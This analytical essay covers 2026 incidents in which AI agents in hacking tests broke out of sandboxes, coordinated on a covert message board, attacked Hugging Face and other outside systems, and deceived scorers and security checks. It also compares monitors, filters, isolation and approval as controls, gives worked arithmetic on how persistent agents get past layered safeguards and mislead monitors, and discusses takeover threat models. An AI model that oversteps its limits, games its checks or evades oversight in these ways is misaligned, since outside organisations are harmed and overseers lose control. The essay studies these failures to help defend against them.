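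Training may explain more of it. According to Cotra, OpenAI said it had trained its agents to work together using an approved tool. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that training might also have rewarded agents jointly, so that each did well when the others did. An agent trained this way could treat another agent's pass as partly its own success. Patel offered this only as a plausible guess, and checking it would require experiments with differently trained models.

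Cotra also pointed out that the altruism was "not absolute". Agents made sacrifices when the benefit to the others was large, but often refused when it was small. The agent that abandoned its experiment on the scorer minutes before submitting its answer had estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%, and thought the others already had strong enough evidence about the cheat they planned to use.

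The agents are best described as wanting tests like theirs to be passed, preferably their own but also those of other agents. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face, so the assigned task probably still came first for most of them, though it no longer did for the volunteers.

Wanting other agents to pass a test is not hostile, because it does not require harming anyone. But nobody assigned that aim, so cancelling one agent's task does not remove it. As long as any other agent is stuck, an agent working for the group has a reason to continue and to keep the message board open. It also has a reason to collect access and tools that might be useful to somebody later, as many of the agents did.

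Scheming would also require the agents to hide that aim, and they made little effort to hide their cooperation from people. The sacrifices are therefore not goal-driven circumvention, scheming, or hostility. Goal-driven circumvention is still a valid category despite the objection about deception, but it does not cover everything the agents did.

### Gone rogue, or only gone too far?

Much of the public argument has been about whether the agents had "gone rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said they had not, and that the system had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, accepted the term if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals.

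Hobbhahn's distinction is the more accurate one. OpenAI had told each agent to attack one program through one flaw, so the agents did not do what they were asked. Hobbhahn added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The distinction should also allow that an agent without malicious goals may still have goals that nobody gave it.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, commenting on the UK test in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, was also wary of the word "rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. In Mitchell's view, calling that going rogue could obscure the human decisions that had made the incident possible. Those decisions matter, and AISI has acknowledged several of its own. But a request to hack better explains why an agent looked for weaknesses in software than why it covered up what it had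 done when a stranger challenged it. In the same article, Hobbhahn stressed that similar behaviour had appeared at several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. This suggests that the cause is not peculiar to one company's training or one badly designed test.

Two more cases weaken OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face incident as an outlier. In September, Willison drew attention to an undisclosed attack that OpenAI's agents had made in May on RubyGems, a public library of code. Cotra mentioned another case, from OpenAI's account, in which an agent could not complete a biology task because a tool it needed did not exist. That agent also broke out of its containment and cheated. The number of agents that worked together in July may still have been exceptional.

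If OpenAI were right that the behaviour depended on unusual circumstances, that would support the view that the agents were not hostile. We would expect non-hostile agents to circumvent safeguards only when something blocks a task, whereas an adversary would look for opportunities in ordinary circumstances too. But OpenAI's claim is about how often such incidents will happen, and a developer that cannot guarantee solvable tasks should expect more of them.

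### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra's own assessment is much more alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra put the incident over 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover, which would begin with the AI company. Cotra thought that if the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness grew by the same amount again, the agents might keep a hidden group running inside the company. That group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more of its work to AI, and governments and armies would increasingly depend on its models.

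The agents in July were more ambitious than those in earlier cases. Cotra recalled that the most ambitious cheating described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lasted only hours. In one case, a single agent accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks and tried to hack into METR to restore it. The July agents worked on their projects for about five days, and some of those projects could have continued for weeks.

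The 50% figure is a judgement, because there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover. It also depends on the agents beginning to care whether people notice them, and the records show little sign of that. Cotra thought these agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people.

The next incident supports both sides. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents in a separate test found keys that the first group had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters by 19 July. The first group's work had therefore helped another group after the first was gone, without any person arranging this. A scheming system would want that kind of access, but it would also want to avoid detection, and these agents set off an alarm. Cotra described them as "really loud" and said that OpenAI had shut them down very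 quickly.

Part of Cotra's argument applies even if the agents never become hostile. Agents stuck on an impossible test would benefit from launching unmonitored agents with instructions to help them cheat, and would have to hide these helpers from the company's staff to keep them running. An agent with a long enough task could thus take many of the same steps as one with a secret agenda, and outside observers would find it difficult to tell the two apart until the task was over.

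### Telling circumvention from scheming

Cancelling the task is one way to find out what an agent is after. Watching how it conceals things offers several others:

| What to observe | Expected if the agent is circumventing | Expected if it is scheming | The Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it deceives | Whoever can fail its task or block its next step | Anyone who might discover its aims | Mainly the scorer and automated security checks |
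| Monitoring that is not in its way | Leaves it alone | Weakens it when it can | The investigators saw agents evade only checks that blocked them |
| A choice between a better score and staying unnoticed | Takes the score | Sometimes gives up the score | Not tested |
| Questions after the score is final | Has no reason to lie | May still lie | Not tested |
| After every related task has ended | Stops hiding things | Continues | Unknown, because most runs ended first |

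An experimenter could test whom an agent deceives by giving it three versions of the same impossible task. The versions differ only in who the agent is told will read its record: a program that decides its score, a person who decides its score, or a researcher who cannot affect its score. If Cotra is right, an agent that forges its record to fool the program will also forge it to fool the person who decides the score. An agent that is only trying to pass should be honest with the researcher, so if it forges the record there too, it is hiding something for a reason other than its score.

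That reason could still be loyalty to other agents, because a researcher who learns how one agent cheated may stop the rest from doing it. The experimenter would therefore need to ensure that no other agent was still working on a similar task, and that the tested agent knew this and believed the researcher could not change its score. An agent that had learned to forge records might also do so out of habit, so a single forgery would prove little. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if, across hundreds of runs, forgery became more common as the researcher came closer to discovering some other activity.

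Honest behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a scheming model that recognised the experiment could tell the researcher the truth and wait for a better opportunity. These tests are therefore better at exposing scheming than at ruling it out.

Nobody can currently study the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that even its own researchers could not use it. Cotra called the model a "tremendously useful scientific artifact" and argued that OpenAI, and ideally outside researchers, should be able to study it under much tighter security. Until that happens, the best available subject is GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released model that also took part.

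## Which controls goal-driven circumvention defeats

Developers have to choose controls for their agents before anyone has run such experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol. Engineers traditionally back up an unreliable safeguard with another one. This works less well against an actor that keeps trying than against bad luck, as some arithmetic with invented numbers shows.

Suppose two independent layers of protection each fail by chance 1 time in 100. An accident causes harm only when both fail together, which happens 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose an agent has to get past both layers to finish its task, and can try 100 different routes past each one, each with a 2% chance of working. The chance that all 100 routes past a layer fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the agent gets past that layer about 87% of the time and past both about 75% of the time. Adding three more such layers would cut the odds of an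 accident to 1 in 10 billion, but the agent would still get past all five about half the time.

This result assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that 2 layers in every 100 contain a flaw that any attempt would find, and the other 98 contain none. A single attempt still succeeds 2% of the time, but if the first one fails, so will the next 99. Even after 100 attempts, the agent gets past one layer only 2% of the time and past both only 1 time in 2,500. How well a layer withstands repeated attempts therefore depends heavily on how many different weaknesses it has.

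OpenAI's package store had several weaknesses. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through a different weakness about 47 hours later. A large program with many functions is closer to the first calculation, and a computer with no network connection is closer to the second.

A developer can also limit the number of attempts, which works best when the barrier is already strong. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, stops an agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past a layer, an agent has about a 6% chance of getting past it in three attempts and about a 33% chance in 20. But auto mode's classifier let through 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's own test. If those misses were independent, an agent that attempted three such actions would get at least one through 43% of the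 time, and an agent that attempted 20 would almost always succeed.

### What a full adversary would add

An adversary is harder to stop than the agent in this example, because it also attacks controls that are not in its way. It might disable an alarm that has not yet gone off, wait for a holiday weekend to act, or create an account months before using it. By contrast, the attempts to evade security in the Hugging Face attack seemed "fairly myopic" to Greenblatt and colleagues.

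The agents did prepare in some ways. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents gave themselves two administrator accounts in the package store on 26 June. On 13 July, agents with a working attack on the rebuilt store held it back until others gave a signal. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. An adversary could have used those credentials against OpenAI's alarms. OpenAI does not report that the agents did so, but a developer who relies on agents leaving the alarms alone is protected only until an alarm gets in the way of a task.

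### Written rules

A written rule prevents errors by warning those who did not know about a danger. It does much less to stop an actor who has read it and has a reason to break it. OpenAI told its agents that they would fail if they used any flaw except the specified one, and hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to break the rule without failing.

The wording of instructions still seems to matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, whereas the instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models are shorter and more generic. OpenAI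 changed the software at the same time, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

A hundredfold reduction might still not have been enough. It would have left seven of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and only one was needed to find and share the exposed credentials.

### Filters that look for harmful requests

Filters on requests have a different weakness, because the request is often harmless. Schneier and Raghavan argue in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) that filtering out bad instructions could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because "the instructions were fine".

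This argument describes circumvention well in general but fits that incident rather poorly. The agents had instructions to hack a program, and OpenAI had switched off filters that it later found would have flagged their work on ExploitGym as unsafe. The argument fits the training task of 8 May better. No filter would stop a request to complete a spreadsheet, yet the agent that received it ended up attacking the package store.

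Filters on actions have a better chance, because an attack on the store is recognisable whatever the user asked for. Codex has an optional reviewer, a second model that checks any action requiring extra permissions. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the records from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. But replaying old records cannot show what the agents would have done after being blocked at the first dangerous step. They would probably have tried something else, and the reviewer would have had to catch that too.

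### The Genie coefficient

If the request reveals so little, testers could measure the distance between the request and what the agent did. Schneier proposes such a measure in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*. The name puns on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and refers to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes in ways the wisher regrets.

Schneier describes two types of failure. A "Dionysus" genie takes the words literally and delivers something nobody wanted, as the god did when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A "golem" genie does the right thing but harms whatever is in the way, like an agent that books a flight by hacking the airline. Goal-driven circumvention is mostly of the golem type. Schneier excludes plain failure, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures, and cases where an outsider tricks the agent.

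The coefficient has no formula yet, but Schneier gives a fairly detailed design for the tests behind it. Testers would put agents in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools they could misuse and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. They would check whether the agent did what a reasonable person would take the request to mean, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and freedom to act) to find out which limits work. The tests would also measure whether the agent did the job, so it could not earn a perfect score by stalling or asking endless questions.

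Schneier wants to score agents on their worst behaviour, which suits this problem. When a developer runs a thousand agents, one may get around a safeguard even if their average behaviour is good. The reasonable-person standard is less suitable because it concerns what the user meant. An agent that skips a company's security review because an employee told it to has understood the request correctly, so testers would have to count the damage to the company separately.

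### Shared logins and permitted tools

The agents built their first message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI had given many of them the same login for the package store, and in May they used it to leave one another notes. A login keeps out strangers, including anyone who wanders in by mistake, but it does not control what a legitimate user does inside, and a goal-driven agent is usually a legitimate user. When many agents share one login, staff also find it harder to tell which agent did something, and cannot shut out one agent without shutting out all of them.

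OpenAI removed the shared login from new tasks after the store broke down in early July. Within three days agents had another message board, and according to Greenblatt and colleagues they needed only the minimal permissions for installing a package. Removing the login did not stop agents from communicating because they could still send messages with a tool that OpenAI meant them to use.

Narrow permissions did better. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single Hugging Face server. The agent could use them to read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's system blocked it from looking more widely or reading stored secrets. This kind of limit works the same way whatever the holder wants. But an agent may be able to find a broader credential, as others in the same attack did.

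### Isolation

Isolation should also work whatever the agent's motive, as long as the agent has no way out. In OpenAI's sandboxes, the package store provided one, and the barriers separating agents from each other and from the internet both depended on it. This undermines the arithmetic's assumption that layers fail independently. If the route past the first layer also leads past the second, the agent gets past both 87% of the time, as often as it would get past the first alone.

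OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, so that a group of agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. Independence is the right aim, but agents don't have to defeat every control at once. They can get past one, keep that opening, and pass on what they have learned to others working on the next. More layers mainly give defenders time, which helps only if somebody notices the first breach and repairs it.

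Isolation held in some cases. When agents took over a customer's program on Modal's platform, Modal confirmed that they had not compromised the platform's isolation. The UK AI Security Institute's sandbox also held in its July tests, though no agent tried to break out.

### Alarms that staff overruled, and alarms they obeyed

An alarm is enough if someone who can stop the agent responds to it. Agents that make little effort to hide from people should be easy to detect, and OpenAI detected them several times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in May an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

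On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into the network. The responders had worked out much of what was happening two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They may have thought this activity was normal in a hacking test. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before the alert, and they kept them until 5 July.

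Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. The alert on 5 July got a much stronger response. Staff found unauthorised accounts and software, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages to one another, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Schneier observes in *AIs as Modern Genies* that software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path nobody wants. OpenAI repaired the store, which had failed in the usual way for software, and put the agents that had continued down such a path back to work with it.

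OpenAI also acted on an alert that came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read the 956 secrets and took control of one of the machines running the store.

The UK institute, AISI, was faster. Its monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI acknowledges that the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and that real-time monitoring of the test could have caught them sooner. An agent set off the monitoring by trying to get round another control, a restriction on GitHub, whereas an adversary would have been more likely to check for monitoring first.

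OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. It may matter more that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring also needs records that agents cannot alter, since some of these agents were trying to forge theirs.

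### Human approval

The maintainer who refused the malicious code in the UK test was well placed to do so, with a specific change to judge and nothing to gain from the agent's task. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir also warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. AISI nonetheless thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

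People who supervise coding agents are in nearly the opposite position. They may get dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, each interrupting a task they want finished. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of these requests, compared with 93% in an earlier account. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read. Many users had stopped reading the requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them.

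To test people's attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

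The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for making its classifier the default. Selection may also explain part of the decline over a session, if the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain fully.

The results also suggest that commands that look innocent to the classifier tend to look innocent to a person as well, though the numbers are small. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their judgement had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a person behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

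Users have the authority to turn off approval requests on their own computers, so doing so is not circumvention. An employee who turns off requests the company requires, in order to finish faster, is doing much the same as the Kentucky operator who defeated the interlock on his press. Anthropic says one of its customers, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of the requests were drifting towards skipping the checks entirely. Asking for approval too often thus gives people a reason to bypass the requests, and changing the design is a better way to address this than disciplining them.

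Agents, like people, can approve actions carelessly. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had given an order to go ahead. Greenblatt and colleagues counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. One agent considered whether to check a signature, then apparently ran the script without checking.

### The controls compared

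The last column of this table is based on general security reasoning, because none of the 2026 incidents clearly involved an adversary in the full sense.

| Control | Against accident | Against circumvention | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Help anyone who did not know the danger | Weak, though clear instructions can reduce attempts | Almost no use |
| Filters on requests | Little use, because the request is usually harmless | Little use, for the same reason | Stop crude requests but miss disguised ones |
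| Automated review of actions | Catches many mistakes | Catches most attempts, but needs a limit on retries | Weaker, because an adversary can study it first |
| Shared logins | Keep out people who stray in | Fail, because the agent already has one | Fail once somebody steals one |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, unless a broader credential is within reach | The same, but an adversary will look harder for one |
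| Isolation with a permitted opening | Usually holds | Fails if persistent attempts find a flaw in the opening | Fails in the same way, perhaps unnoticed |
| Isolation with no opening | Holds | Holds, if it has no hidden flaw | Holds, unless an insider helps |
| Alarms | Work if somebody responds | Work if somebody stops the agent quickly | Weaker, because an adversary hides or disables them |
| Approval by a busy user | Weak | Weak | Weak |
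| Approval by an independent reviewer | Strong | Held in the UK test, narrowly | Uncertain, because an adversary can deceive or bribe the reviewer |

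## How to reduce circumvention, and who has reason to pay for it

A barrier that stops 98 of every 100 attempts will eventually fail if the attempts continue. Engineers who design machine guards therefore try to reduce the attempts first, by finding and removing whatever makes operators want to bypass the guards.

Their main reference is ISO 14119, a standard on interlocks from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition, covers defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". This means disabling or bypassing an interlock by hand or with readily available objects, such as ordinary hand tools or untracked spare keys, so that someone uses the machine without the necessary protection or in a way its designer did not intend. A designer therefore has to plan for a hurried operator with a screwdriver, but not for a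 specialist who builds equipment to attack the lock. That operator acts on purpose, unlike the people in most accident planning, but has far less skill and patience than the attacker a security engineer plans for.

The standard also sets the order of the designer's measures, which *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from the interlock manufacturer Fortress Safety, describes in four steps. The designer follows the basic rules for choosing and installing the interlock, then checks whether anyone would still have a motive to defeat it. If so, the designer tries to remove the motive, and makes the interlock harder to defeat only if some motive remains. For that last step, the safety magazine SHP lists keeping the interlock out of reach, coding it so that a substitute part will not work, and running regular tests that reveal tampering.

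The order matters because a stronger lock leaves the operator with the same slow job. After the fatal accident, the Kentucky employer moved the switch higher, but this did not remove the reason an operator wanted the press door open during set-up. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to an earlier edition that giving a machine another mode of operation can remove the temptation.

German practice goes further by treating a high incentive to defeat a machine's safeguards as a defect. According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, such a machine counts as unsafe, and nobody may operate it. Manufacturers and the firms that run the machines share the legal duty.

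### Scoring the incentive

The German accident insurers drew up a table for finding such incentives, and ISO 14119 includes a version of it in an annex. Each row is a job on the machine, such as setting it up, clearing faults or cleaning. The assessor notes which operating modes allow the job and whether it is possible with the safeguard working. The assessor then scores the benefits of bypassing the safeguard, such as speed or a better view, as 0 for none, + for slight or ++ for considerable.

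Take a machine that trims cardboard with a moving blade behind an interlocked guard. During set-up, the operator adjusts the blade about 20 times a shift. With the guard working, each adjustment takes three minutes, because the operator has to stop the machine, open the guard, move the blade, close the guard, restart the machine and check the cut. With the interlock bypassed, the operator can watch the blade while adjusting it, and each adjustment takes one minute. Bypassing the interlock therefore saves about 40 minutes a shift.

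The manufacturer now adds a set-up mode. With the guard open, the blade moves at a quarter of its normal speed, and only while the operator holds down a button. An adjustment takes 75 seconds in this mode, so bypassing saves 15 seconds each time, or five minutes a shift.

| Gain from bypassing the guard during set-up | Before | With the slow-speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Faster work | ++ | + |
| Better view of the blade | ++ | 0 |
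| Fewer interruptions | ++ | 0 |

Some incentive to bypass remains. Setting up a bypass took about 12 minutes on average in the German cases, so an operator who left it in place would start to save time overall during the third shift. The regular tests for tampering are useful against this. The slow mode also does not help with a fault that appears only at full speed, and it lets people work close to a moving blade, although the blade moves slowly and stops when they let go of the button.

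*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial in four companies of a longer checklist, with 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. Safety staff used it to rate how likely people were to bypass a particular safeguard during a particular activity. Of the 46 ratings, 7 were high, 13 significant, 24 moderate and 2 low.

The ratings often depended more on the job than on the device. On one conveyor, the staff rated the same interlocked enclosure high for clearing jams but only moderate for cleaning and maintenance. At another company, all eight ratings were significant, and in every case the staff had recorded that the job required removing the guard because the machine had no special mode for it. The study recommends slow-speed modes, which are meant for this situation.

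More than half the ratings were moderate, so the checklist seems better at picking out the worst cases than at ranking the rest. The result also depends on who fills it in, and the study advises safety staff, who do not run the machines, to include people who do. The trial tested whether the checklist was usable and whether its ratings seemed right to the staff, but it did not measure whether people bypassed safeguards less often afterwards.

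The wider policy has also had mixed results. DGUV observes that accidents from defeated safeguards keep happening, even though manufacturers and operators must now prevent incentives to defeat them. Older machines may explain part of this, since a design rule does little for a press bought decades ago.

### Bypassing with permission

Plants sometimes have to take a safeguard out of service. For example, a technician testing the sensor that stops a tank from overfilling may need to disconnect it from the valve it controls. Refineries and chemical plants commonly handle this with a bypass permit, which lists the device, the reason, the substitute protection, who approved the bypass and when it ends. The technician might get four hours, during which a colleague watches the tank's level, ready to close the valve by hand. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process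 plants, allows operation to continue during a bypass only if an analysis has shown that the substitute measures reduce the risk enough.

A permit system requires anyone who wants to bypass a safeguard to ask someone who can refuse. The time limit helps prevent people from leaving a bypass in place after the job that called for it, which was common in the German cases. Permits also record why people want a bypass. At the Bayer plant, an operator applying to bypass the temperature interlock would have had to write down that the heater could not quite reach the required temperature. After a few such applications, an engineer might have repaired the heater.

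Permits can fail the way approval requests in Claude Code do, which users accept almost every time. A manager who signs 30 permits a day probably does not read them, and an operator who has to wait until morning for a signature has a new reason to go ahead without one. A plant can limit both problems by counting its permits and treating repeated requests for the same device as a design fault.

### Giving agents fewer reasons

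An impossible task is the worst case in the German table's terms, because nobody can do it with the restriction in place. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards should now confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route.

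An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training a model on defective tasks does it lasting damage. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. It then tested this model and eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the task had no honest solution. Anthropic reports that the specially trained model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while the production models never did.

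All 80 environments in the experiment had a defect. By comparison, when Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 to check them, it flagged just over 10% for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. The experiment therefore shows that defective environments can produce this behaviour, but not how much they contributed to any real incident. Defective environments are also hard to find. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

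Developers cannot remove every impossible task from a test of what the strongest models can do, because they may not know in advance which tasks are impossible and which are merely hard. An agent on such a test needs a permitted way to give up. Anthropic's fourth incident, in January 2026, shows what can happen when that way fails. During a hacking exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for the target, broke into an unrelated organisation's system and read one person's private information.

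The broken command, like the damaged gate at the Lerwick fish factory, was a permitted route that could not be used. A working command would probably have prevented the break-in, because the model tried to use it before it attacked anyone outside. But this is a single run, and a way out helps only if the agent is willing to take it. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Such agents might need training that rewards an honest report of failure more than a breach.

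### Making breaches harder and easier to catch

Some agents will keep trying even when they could stop, so developers also need the later steps of the machine designer's process. Narrower access is the closest equivalent to moving a switch out of reach. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly right, because the models reached the internet through connections someone had left open by mistake. This reasoning applies less to cases like OpenAI's, where agents discovered unknown flaws in a service the tests needed.

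Anthropic now asks its partners to let a model search for such flaws before the real test. The model tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The developer can then benefit from the agents' persistence, much as a factory might by asking its operators which machine guards they could get past.

Explicit limits also help and take little effort to add. Anthropic wants prompts to use "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a model can follow the instruction even if it turns out to have access. Anthropic tested the effect of such limits by restarting the models partway through the incidents and changing what they read. The share of restarts in which Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company fell from about 69% to about 23% when the company's system displayed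 a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the user's instructions forbade it.

The effect of a reminder can fade quickly. When Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With three steps between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time. A warning at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end, so a developer might do better to repeat it whenever an agent approaches a boundary.

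Live monitoring can end a run before the harm occurs. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape or probe a test environment, stops the task and alerts a person. The company reports that the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, but it designed the classifier after studying them. Older monitors are a better guide to how well such tools work on new behaviour. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by the internal research model, whose run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise.

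Another monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model's break-in mainly because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning. A developer would therefore benefit from running two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without.

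The main changes announced by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cover similar ground:

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and training | More training against exploiting flaws in scorers and tools | Solvability checks before tests, and removal of defective training tasks | Checks that the intended route works |
| Access | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a restricted cache of web pages | No internet access in cyber tests by default | Internet access only with a specific justification |
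| Monitoring | Monitoring of reasoning and actions, eventually wherever a model has tools | Live blocking in tests and high-risk training | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Response | Tools to halt tests across the company, and clearer authority to stop them | An immediate end to the task and an alert to staff | Limits set in advance on what an agent could do outside its task |

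OpenAI also allows live web pages to be fetched for some research, case by case, and AISI now requires a reason for internet access. Both rules resemble a bypass permit, though neither organisation mentions a time limit.

### Will customers pay for these controls?

These measures take money and time. In April 2026, before it knew about any of its incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. After the incidents, it suspended some tests and kept its riskier training environments closed for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had paused some model work too.

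There is a reasonable case that ordinary commercial pressure will lead every developer to do the same. A bank will not want an agent that breaks into its suppliers' systems to finish a report, because the bank would be held responsible, so developers who sell to banks have a reason to build agents that stay within bounds. The products on sale in July did have safeguards that the research set-ups lacked. OpenAI's finding that its product software and instructions cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold seems to confirm this.

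OpenAI calls the experiments behind that figure preliminary and says only that the rate "can drop" this far. It attributes the drop to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to Codex's in another, and it doesn't give the number of runs or the rate before the change. The test used hacking tasks, so the result may not carry over to an agent doing someone's accounts.

Anthropic similarly states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. But its cyber classifiers would have triggered almost at once, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. This is good evidence that the safeguards block people who want help with hacking, but not that they would stop an agent whose assigned task is harmless.

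Commercial pressure is also weak where the breach benefits the customer. The man whose agent found a way to book gym classes months early got what he wanted, and the harm fell on another member. Customers will pay to prevent harm to themselves, but Hugging Face was not a customer in the tests that led to the attack on it.

People outside the company can demand compensation only if they find out about a breach. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its July review had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems. Anthropic had not noticed either until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed the January incident, which it found in August. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report and no bad publicity, so a careful developer can look worse than a careless one while breaches stay hidden.

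Persistence also helps sell agents, because customers want ones that do not give up at the first error. OpenAI describes models that work persistently for long periods as crucial for solving complex problems. It is hard to sell customers an agent that stops at a deliberate restriction but works around an ordinary fault, because the two can look alike to the agent during a task. A developer that makes its agent too cautious may lose customers to a competitor before anyone has seen the benefit of that caution.

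The market can reward a safe product, but the biggest gap in this incentive is in research, before there is a product. The worst incidents of 2026 came from such work. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, and the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real companies had no paying users, so no customer could have rejected those set-ups or asked for better ones. At this stage, the pressure to release a model quickly may work against safety.

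Anthropic does not seem to trust competition to solve this. It has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its work, to guard against a race to the bottom. If a month of checking training environments delays a release, a company that skips the checks gets ahead of its rivals. Established companies sometimes welcome rules because the rules also burden their rivals, but this argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

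### What regulators have done

The European Union has moved furthest towards enforcement. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

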